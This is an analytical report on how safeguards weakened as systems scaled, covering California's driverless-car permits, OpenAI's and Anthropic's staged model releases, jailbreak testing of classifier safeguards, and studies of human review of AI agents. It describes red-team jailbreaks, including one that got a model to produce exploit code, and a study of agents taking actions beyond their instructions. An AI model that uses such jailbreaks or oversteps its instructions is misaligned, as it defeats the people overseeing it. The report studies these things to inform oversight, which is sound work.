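The narrower power probably made it easier for the DMV to act. Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County in 2025. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to end all of those rides, leave the cars on the freeways, or hope that Waymo would agree to take them off.

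### Was it right to lift the limits?

Waymo says its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. It counts its own crashes from reports it must file with the federal government. For the human rate, it uses police crash records from the places it operates and adds an estimate for unreported injury crashes.

Chance can't explain a gap this large. If human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 in all, Waymo would have had about 194. Random variation in Waymo's count would only move the 82% to between about 80% and 85%. The human rate is more open to dispute, because it depends on Waymo's choice of comparison and on the estimate for unreported crashes. But even if the true human rate were half the one Waymo used, its cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

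The reinsurer Swiss Re has done some outside checking. It compared insurance claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's miles with those of human drivers and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Claims are a useful check because they don't depend on the police attending a crash. But Waymo staff co-wrote the study, and it covered less than a tenth of the present mileage.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. The death rate on American roads is a little over one per 100 million miles, so only three or four deaths would be expected with human drivers over this distance, too few for a firm comparison.

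On city streets, letting Waymo drive without a person at the wheel and over a wider area looks like a justified relaxation of safeguards. The case for freeways is weaker. Most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets, because public freeway rides started only in 2025 and stopped for a time in May 2026. The count of injury crashes also leaves out incidents in which a car drives through a work zone and frightens the road crew but hits no one. The safety record is compatible with the freeway ban, because the DMV was worried about a crash that had not happened yet.

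Short tests can miss this kind of fault. Suppose a car wrongly enters a work zone once in every 100,000 freeway miles. It would have about a 78% chance of completing the 25,000 test miles now required for a new type of road without doing so. A fleet with the same fault that drives a million freeway miles a month would do it about ten times a month. A company could therefore pass the test honestly and still put a serious fault on the road, which is a good reason for the DMV to keep its power to reverse a decision. The return to freeways after the June recall is harder to defend, because everyone knew about the fault by then and the fix evidently did not cure it.

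### Company evidence and city objections

The DMV relies on companies for most of what it knows. They write the safety case, count the miles and report the failures, and they can ask to keep trade secrets out of the public version. The DMV may consult outside experts on a safety case but doesn't have to. Its best protection is its power to immediately suspend the permit of a company that misleads it, as it did with Cruise.

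The DMV also has more independent sources of information than it did in 2023. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notices carry no fine, but they give the DMV a record that the company didn't write. The DMV can also demand information based on a credible public report. Video of the Waymo car and the highway patrol spread widely online before the ban became public.

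Unlike a test permit, a deployment permit needs no renewal and remains valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. Nobody therefore has to make the case for serving the public again after a few years, as supporters of video surveillance in France had to do in Parliament. Instead, the DMV has to notice a problem and decide to act.

Cities have little say in these permits. *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) reported that when California issued its first driverless test permit, it required companies to notify local governments. Roughly the same rule applies today. Before deployment, a company must tell each local authority which roads it will use, at what hours, and whom to contact, but the city cannot refuse the deployment. There is a case for this, because a patchwork of city bans could make a regional service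 impossible. But San Francisco's 2023 complaint about fire engines was about a real problem, and the Commission overrode it.

Since July 2026, local emergency officials have had a narrower power that partly addresses that complaint. They can declare an area off limits during an emergency, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The state still decides whether driverless taxis can operate in an area at all.

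## Language models: GPT-2, GPT-3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Developers of language models have mostly decided for themselves when to move from one stage of release to the next, whereas driverless car companies in California need the state's permission. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps during 2019 and opened up access to GPT-3 between 2020 and 2022. In April 2026 Anthropic kept a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nine weeks later the company released a model of the same class to everyone, with new protections. Within three days, a US government order led Anthropic to switch that model off for almost three weeks.

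### GPT-2: four versions in nine months

GPT-2 writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and published them one at a time:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It called the delay an experiment and promised to discuss the strategy publicly after six months.

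Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, and university researchers studied the larger versions. In a Cornell study, people gave the full model's news stories an average credibility rating of 6.91 out of 10, barely higher than the 6.72 for the version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but thought detection at that rate was not enough on its own. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

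The Cornell result was a decent reason to release the largest version, since it added so little. The lack of misuse was weaker evidence, because the public had used only the smaller versions. OpenAI had not said in advance what finding would stop the release, and it could not take back a version that people had already downloaded. The delay could also work only if nobody else built the same thing. In August, two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-size model, which they said had cost about $50,000 to train.

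### GPT-3: a waiting list and a review

OpenAI did not publish the GPT-3 model, which had 175 billion parameters. From 11 June 2020, developers could send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive its reply. OpenAI could therefore monitor how people used GPT-3 and revoke their access, which had been impossible with GPT-2.

Developers had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3, and OpenAI reviewed each application they built on it before it went live. About 300 applications were using the model by March 2021. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI ended the waiting list for developers in the countries it served, saying that progress on safeguards had made this possible. It kept reviewing applications until 9 November 2022, when it stopped requiring developers to register them and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring instead. It launched ChatGPT three weeks later.

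There was a good argument for the change, since monitoring can reveal what users actually do and not just what a developer plans to do. In 2019 OpenAI had worried mainly about disinformation. In March 2022 it reported that it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products.

But OpenAI published no comparison of what the reviews and monitoring each caught. Reviewing every application by hand would also have become very expensive, so it is hard to tell how much the decision was based on evidence rather than cost.

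### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system.

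Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* considered the exploits the more important advance. Attackers have historically exploited only 5–6% of discovered flaws, and writing a good exploit normally takes experts a lot of time.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. This partnership, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, estimated in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that other companies would catch up in six to 18 months.

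*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the warning with the GPT-2 delay and said both had elements of a publicity stunt, though it accepted that the caution might be justified. But Anthropic had much firmer evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. By 22 May, security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the flaws in open-source software that the model rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

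### What became of the April conditions

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to release models of that class widely one day, but said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the safeguards on a less capable Opus model. It also said it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed.

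| | April: Mythos Preview | June: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Now: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | About 50 organisations | The public (Fable); Glasswing partners (Mythos) | Paying customers (Fable); approved security and life science users (Mythos) |
| Permitted uses | Finding and fixing software flaws | General use (Fable); defensive security (Mythos) | The same, plus life science research (Mythos) |
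| Blocking | Safeguards for wide release still to come | Weaker model answers most cybersecurity and biology requests (Fable); cybersecurity blocks lifted (Mythos) | Narrower blocks (Fable); blocks adjusted to the user's work (Mythos) |
| Monitoring | No retention rule announced | Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days | 30 days by default, with exemptions |
| Outside testing | Partners and the UK AI Security Institute | Paid bug hunters, outside firms, US and UK governments | Two outside organisations and the firm Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards |
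| Public report | Due within 90 days | Progress update on 22 May | Unclear whether a fuller report followed |

Anthropic kept its literal promise about Mythos Preview, because Fable 5 is a different model. For safety, that difference matters little compared with the condition about safeguards, because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

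The trial on an Opus model seems to have happened. Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests, while Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offered security professionals less blocking on Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

The limit on access failed at least once. Just Security reported that a group got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. A list of trusted partners offers less protection if the partners' suppliers or the developer's suppliers can also reach the model.

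Anthropic's promised report was due by 6 July. Its update of 22 May came halfway through the period and covered much of what the company had promised, including counts of flaws found and fixed. Anthropic left most of the technical details for later because publishing them before users had installed the fixes would have helped attackers.

### From missing safeguards to a public release

In that update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like this. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations to the project. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic repeated that it had yet to develop the safeguards it needed for a general release. CyberScoop's report on the expansion said that Anthropic would not release such models to the public for that reason.

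Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The main ones are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities to train a competitor, a less capable model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers broadly enough that they also catch many harmless requests, and said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

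At first, Fable 5 did not notify users when one safeguard, triggered by certain requests about developing advanced language models, affected its answer. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, criticised these restrictions and later posted Anthropic's response. The company said hidden safeguards had let it launch sooner with few false positives, but called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible.

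### How good were the safeguards?

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Most jailbreaks are narrow, but Anthropic was most concerned about universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

It offered rewards to outsiders who could find one in Fable 5, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Other outside testers had not found one for long tasks either, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Another partner asked Fable 5 for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of the harmful requests.

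Anthropic also reported that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. The test shows that the safeguards covered the right topics, but it doesn't show that they could withstand an attack, because nobody tried to evade them.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing leaves a lot of room for doubt. Suppose testers would find one every 5,000 hours on average. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be e^(−0.2), or about 82%. At the same rate, attackers who spent 50,000 hours trying would find ten on average, though real attackers may be more or less skilled than the testers and would not share everything they found. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them so slow and costly to develop that it could catch them before anyone used them widely, which is why monitoring after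 release matters so much.

The later evidence is encouraging. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, after more outside testing, it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. But most of these results come from Anthropic's summaries of other people's tests, and the testers' own reports would be stronger evidence.

### The government order of 12 June

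Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government used its export control powers on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

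Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that recalling a model for such a reason would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the rule to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process for doing so. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern. California's DMV, by contrast, told Waymo what it had to fix and gave it the right to a hearing.

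The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

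If Anthropic's comparison with the other models is right, Amazon did not expose anything especially dangerous. But it did find a gap in safeguards that outsiders, governments and Anthropic's staff had already tested for what Anthropic described as thousands of hours.

In response to the suspension, Anthropic also said it would give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also began drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it helps an attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes, and how easily others could learn it. In June the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge whether the Amazon finding was serious.

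### Did Anthropic meet its own condition?

Anthropic's supporters can point out that it did roughly what it said it would. It kept the model from the public while it built safeguards, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. It accepted many false positives to be cautious, and the version without cybersecurity blocks remained limited to approved partners. Its statements of 22 May and 2 June could be consistent with a launch on 9 June if the decisive test results came in the final week.

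Waiting also had disadvantages, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, possibly without good safeguards, and defenders benefited from having capable models early.

Critics can reply that this is a lot to take on trust. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that Anthropic made a public release less than three months after considering all existing safeguards insufficient. Anthropic had not published the standard the safeguards had to meet, and it stood to gain from the launch. The UK institute had made progress despite having only a brief look. Just Security had warned in the spring, before Fable 5 existed, that Glasswing left too much to companies' own judgment.

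The defenders' head start had also been short. By 22 May, open-source developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic had never made patching a condition of release, and many of the reports were recent. Still, the large backlog of known flaws was a reason to want very good safeguards.

The safeguards were probably good enough against the cyberattacks that had worried Anthropic in April. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak before launch, CAISI's reported verdict was favourable, and nothing critical had come to light by September. Outsiders could not have been nearly as confident on 9 June. Anthropic could have fixed this in April by publishing the test its safeguards would have to pass, such as a set number of hours without a universal jailbreak, with the UK institute among the testers. Letting the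 institute finish would probably have delayed the launch by weeks rather than months, and people would have had much less reason to suspect that the company had relaxed its standard.

### What Anthropic has loosened since June

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that a retrained classifier had reduced these blocks by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and educational questions. The company had consulted experts and checked that the classifier generally still caught harmful requests and professional research with dangerous uses. The relaxation looks justified, although the evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests.

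Fable 5.1 brought a bigger change. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported its release on 1 September, with the less restricted Mythos 5.1 still limited to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone could now use Fable to look for software flaws, but not to write exploits for them. In April, Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws had been half the reason for keeping it from the public.

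There are sensible arguments for treating the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them. People need to find flaws in their own software before they can fix them, and Just Security had seen exploitation as the main danger. Less capable models could already find some flaws. But a flaw is useful to an attacker who can write the exploit without Fable's help, and Anthropic has offered little public evidence on how often that happens. It justified the change mainly by citing the benefit to defenders and a fall of around 60% in interruptions per coding session.

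Data retention is harder to defend. In June Anthropic required all business customers to let it store their Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, because some attacks can only be detected across many requests. Many customers disliked this, and Anthropic has since designed a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data on the customer's own systems and runs automated checks there. By default, the customer's staff do any human review, which could be a weakness if the person misusing the model works for the customer.

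But Anthropic relaxed the old rule before the replacement was ready. Since September, eligible customers have been able to use Fable with no retention while they wait, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that this exemption still applies to the current model. The classifiers still work for these customers, many of whom are probably large companies with a lot to lose. Even so, Anthropic had described retention as part of its defence against jailbreaks, and it has not shown that the exempt customers can do without it. This is erosion by the definition used for the other cases, though it may be temporary.

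The exemption also applies to some users who face fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the programme needs stored data to detect bad actors, but lets organisations with an exemption take part without data storage.

### From fifty partners to an application form

Access to Mythos models has widened in steps. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model instructions, and a person must approve each fix. This is a clever way to limit scope, because defenders get the benefits while an attacker can do much less with the model.

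Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All three include Mythos models. Independent researchers can apply for the lowest tier as individuals. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation for the highest tier. The original Glasswing partners moved to that tier automatically.

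In six months, the group that could use a Mythos model directly grew from about 50 chosen organisations to anyone who passed the checks. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their work and meet security requirements, and Anthropic can withdraw access. But it is now much harder to know every user well, and the public cannot see how many applicants Anthropic rejects.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

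OpenAI began with identity checks rather than a closed list. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, two months before Mythos Preview. The company's most capable hacking model at the time, GPT-5.3-Codex, was already generally available, with monitors that could interrupt security work. Users who verified their identity would be interrupted less often, and researchers who needed more freedom could ask for an invitation. The rules still banned stealing data, creating or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission.

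The pilot lasted about ten weeks. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, for vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. It also let CAISI and the UK institute test the new model and its safeguards. The announcement gave no figures on misuse during the pilot.

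OpenAI argued that a company should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that clear criteria and automated checks were fairer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) supports its point, reporting that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Identity checks also work for small defenders without such influence, but they are much better at establishing who someone is than what that person intends to do.

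Organisations therefore also make formal statements about their work and accept OpenAI's special contract terms. OpenAI can enforce these terms, but if a dishonest user attacked someone's systems, the victim probably could not.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of the Trusted Access programme in May. Ordinary users had standard safeguards, verified defenders met fewer refusals, and a small group protecting critical infrastructure could use the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August OpenAI reorganised the access levels for approved users into two tiers under Daybreak, its wider security project, which takes its entry rules from Trusted Access. Daybreak Blue removes the outer layer of automated blocking from the general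 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained for security work.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each one completed a set of advanced hacking requests:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
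| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For these requests, removing the outer layer made almost no difference, because the general model's training still led it to refuse. Permissiveness increased most with the specialised models, and the newer one was far more permissive than the older. In three months, the share of requests that the most permissive model failed to complete fell from about 43% to 5%.

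In May, OpenAI said its safeguards still blocked credential theft, even for approved defenders. In August, it said GPT-5.6-Cyber would write a tool for accessing protected browser data, which GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused to do, and presented this as an improvement. A security tester with the owner's consent may need such a tool, but so may a thief, and the protection now depends mostly on whether OpenAI has approved the right people.

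OpenAI tightened its account security over the same period. From June, individuals using the most permissive models needed protection against phishing, and from September every individual account in Daybreak needed a hardware security key. These steps make it much harder for a criminal to take over an approved account, but they don't address dishonest approved users or models that go beyond their instructions. OpenAI acknowledged the second risk when it urged customers to have risky actions checked automatically.

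OpenAI said it loosened refusals because security researchers had complained, which shows that the restrictions had drawbacks but not that they were unnecessary. The company also continued to hold models back. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that, a few days before the Daybreak announcement, OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because testing had shown critical hacking abilities. It has since released Astra. OpenAI now publishes refusal rates, but figures on how many approved users it has removed for misuse, and how it caught them, would be much better evidence on whether the checks work.

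## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the eight operators, Amsterdam came closest to keeping all its promises, and it did so by abandoning its model. The other seven kept some safeguards, loosened or delayed some, and occasionally added new ones.

| Case | Main safeguards | Legal form | Outcome | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition, London | Limited watchlists, officer checks, deletion of unmatched faces, evidence on bias before further use | Police policy and outside advice; a court called deletion "crucial" | The Met kept deletion and officer checks, tightened its written rules and match threshold, lengthened watchlists, and produced the bias evidence late | Courts, on lawfulness only |
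| Video surveillance, France | Major events only, no facial recognition, human decisions, an evaluation, an end date | Statute | Parliament apparently kept the ban and human decisions, received one evaluation, widened the event limit and renewed the pilot twice | Prefects, courts and Parliament |
| Robodebt, Australia | An officer's check before each debt | Departmental practice under a benefits statute | The department removed most checks and later restored a few | Courts, which no decisive case reached until 2019 |
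| Universal Credit advances, UK | A caseworker's decision, reports on fairness | Departmental statements | The department kept caseworker decisions but published detailed fairness results more than three years into national use | Nobody directly; MPs and auditors could apply pressure |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Bias tests, three steps of human review, no use without assurance against discrimination | City policy and a public register | The city kept them and cancelled the model | The city's executive, answerable to the council |
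| Crime Anticipation System, Netherlands | Comparison with teams that lacked it, forecasts for places only, officers' discretion | Pilot plan and police practice | Evaluators dropped the comparison; police kept the other two and later removed neighbourhood statistics | The police themselves |
| Driverless cars, California | A safety driver, limits on roads and hours, incident reports | Regulations and permits | The state loosened conditions by stages, then suspended Cruise and restricted Waymo | Two state agencies |
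| Language models, OpenAI and Anthropic | Limited access, review of applications, safeguards before wide release | Company statements and terms of use | The companies widened access; OpenAI replaced reviews with monitoring; Anthropic built safeguards and later loosened some | The companies; the US government intervened once |

### Which kinds of condition lasted

Outright bans and automatic settings lasted best. France still seems to ban facial recognition in its video software. The Dutch police never used their forecasts to score individuals, and the Met's system still deletes the templates of people who match nobody. These rules take almost no staff time, and nobody has to decide case by case how far they apply.

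Scope limits that are a matter of degree did worse, and in London and France they loosened more than any others. The police can always add another offence to those that justify putting someone on a watchlist, and a minister can always decide that another building is at particular risk of terrorism. Each extension may be reasonable, and there is no obvious point at which to object.

Officials kept human review, at least in name, almost everywhere they had promised it. Robodebt lost most of its checks, but those were a working practice that nobody had promised to keep. Even where human review remains, the reviewer may catch very little.

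Operators usually did some sort of evaluation, often late, but they rarely acted on bad results. Amsterdam stopped after a poor result, while the Dutch police expanded nationwide after one. Only France had a binding end date. That deadline led to the software being switched off for months and forced a vote, but one example is too few to rank end dates against the other safeguards.

California greatly loosened its conditions because the goal was to take the driver out of the car. But its regulator could restore a limit within days, as it did with Waymo on the freeways. That made the loosening less risky than a similar change by an operator with no outside oversight.

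### Five explanations for weaker safeguards

The simplest explanation for why safeguards fail at scale is that the work grows beyond what reviewers can check. Robodebt fits this best, because its plan covered far more cases than officers could review, and the department designed the process to run without most of them. London doesn't fit, because the Met now scans about 170 times as many faces in a year as in all its trials together, but officers get only about ten alerts per deployment, partly because the Met raised the threshold for a match. More volume is a problem only if more of it reaches the reviewers, and the operator has a good deal of control over that.

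Some conditions apply only during the pilot. The clearest example is California's monthly report on hard braking, which companies stop sending when they begin public service. But in France, Parliament has loosened the limits even though it still calls the programme an experiment.

Sometimes the decision to expand comes before the evaluation. Australian ministers had approved robodebt before its pilot started, while Amsterdam waited for the results and followed them. The Dutch crime forecasts are harder to classify, because several police teams adopted them during the pilot but the evaluation appeared before the national announcement. The evaluation still made little difference, because nobody had said what result would stop the expansion.

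Police forces also find new uses for a system, whether or not it works well. In London, arrests and a low rate of false alerts helped the Met argue for more cameras, and it has since used the technology at a protest and put it on officers' phones. Dutch police teams used their forecasts for other crimes after a pilot found no sign that burglary had fallen. A force that already has the software and data can easily add another use.

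The remaining explanation is that nobody outside the operator can enforce the condition. This fits the British advances model best, because MPs and a charity could ask for fairness results but the department could decide when to publish them. Amsterdam doesn't fit, since the city stopped Smart Check even though its outside advisers had no power to stop it. The French Parliament could have kept every limit in the 2023 law but chose not to, so outside power doesn't guarantee that a condition survives.

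An early decision to expand and the lack of an outside enforcer probably explain the most about whether safeguards survive. They also reinforce each other, since an operator that has already decided to expand and answers to nobody has little reason to look for bad news. Volume mainly helps explain why human review fails, a question researchers have studied directly.

### What policies assume about human review

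Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green thought that all three approaches fail. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody click a button. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. American judges, for example, frequently override recommendations to release a defendant, and several studies found them harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. As for "meaningful" involvement, the policies that require it don't define it. (The evidence on judges is not all bad. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, mentions research in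 which some judges did better than the algorithm.)

Green also argued that human review makes people comfortable with algorithms they might otherwise reject and lets managers blame a junior employee when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to show that the planned review works before adopting an algorithm, and then to win public approval. None of the police forces or welfare agencies in the eight cases seems to have tested its reviewers this way before expanding.

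### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Recent experiments suggest that it occurs but is far from universal. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answers. Members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice.

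*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts on pathology samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed a wrong answer to a right one 29 times and a right answer to a wrong one 38 times. Those 38 mistakes are about 7% of all the assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the experts must have followed a larger share of the advice that was wrong. Time pressure left the number of these mistakes about the same but seemed to make them more serious.

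The choice of participants affects the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts doing their own kind of work. Many of the other nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence comes from real work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. A technical fault then fed the tool wrong data, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study what staff do when a score is wrong,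 with data on 11,802 reports.

Staff were good at noticing risk that the score had missed. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported their judgment. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

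Staff were less good at dismissing false alarms. The tool marked the riskiest reports, which staff had to investigate unless a supervisor agreed to drop them. They investigated 66% of the marked reports, and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it helped that staff heard the call themselves, could look up the correct records, and had learned to do the job before the score existed. The study is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and staff may have spotted some high-risk families from the call alone, without judging that the score was wrong. Still, spotting those families may be good enough for a safeguard.

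### When a person makes the result worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They used standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

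The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people were, the combination beat them by 0.46. If the AI was, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One research team had used the same design for several tasks, and two of them show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

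Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. In the hotel task, people did little better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

Newer systems have not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that combinations of people and AI showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone, but a loss of 0.35 against whichever of the two did better alone. The loss is less certain because it is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results. AI agents did most of the reviewing, and the researchers checked only small samples. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which few earlier experiments had tested.

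These averages suggest that a reviewer who improves a mediocre system's decisions during a pilot may make a much better version's decisions worse a few years later. But average accuracy is only one reason to have a reviewer. A person can also answer for the decision, hear an appeal, or stop a rare disaster that hardly affects the average.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of steps, such as editing files or sending messages, so its reviewer has much more to check than a single score. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. They fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that passed the automatic tests. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed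 the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

Seeing a fault seemed to keep participants alert, but only briefly. Straight after a task in which the tests had exposed a fault, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The samples are small, and the 11 tasks came from only six people. If the effect is real, reviewers will perform best in an early pilot, when they often see the system fail, and will get worse as it improves.

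Asking people for permission doesn't reliably stop an agent from going beyond its instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group decided on each action separately. The other set standing rules (allow, ask me, or never) for four kinds of action. This second group mostly chose "ask me" and then said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, people had personally approved 133. Yan's figures imply that about 60% of the excessive actions got through in this group, compared with about 40% in the group that decided on each action. Even 40% is high for a design that asks every time, though people may be more careful with their own money and email than in a simulation.

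A better display may help less than hoped. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tried it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.

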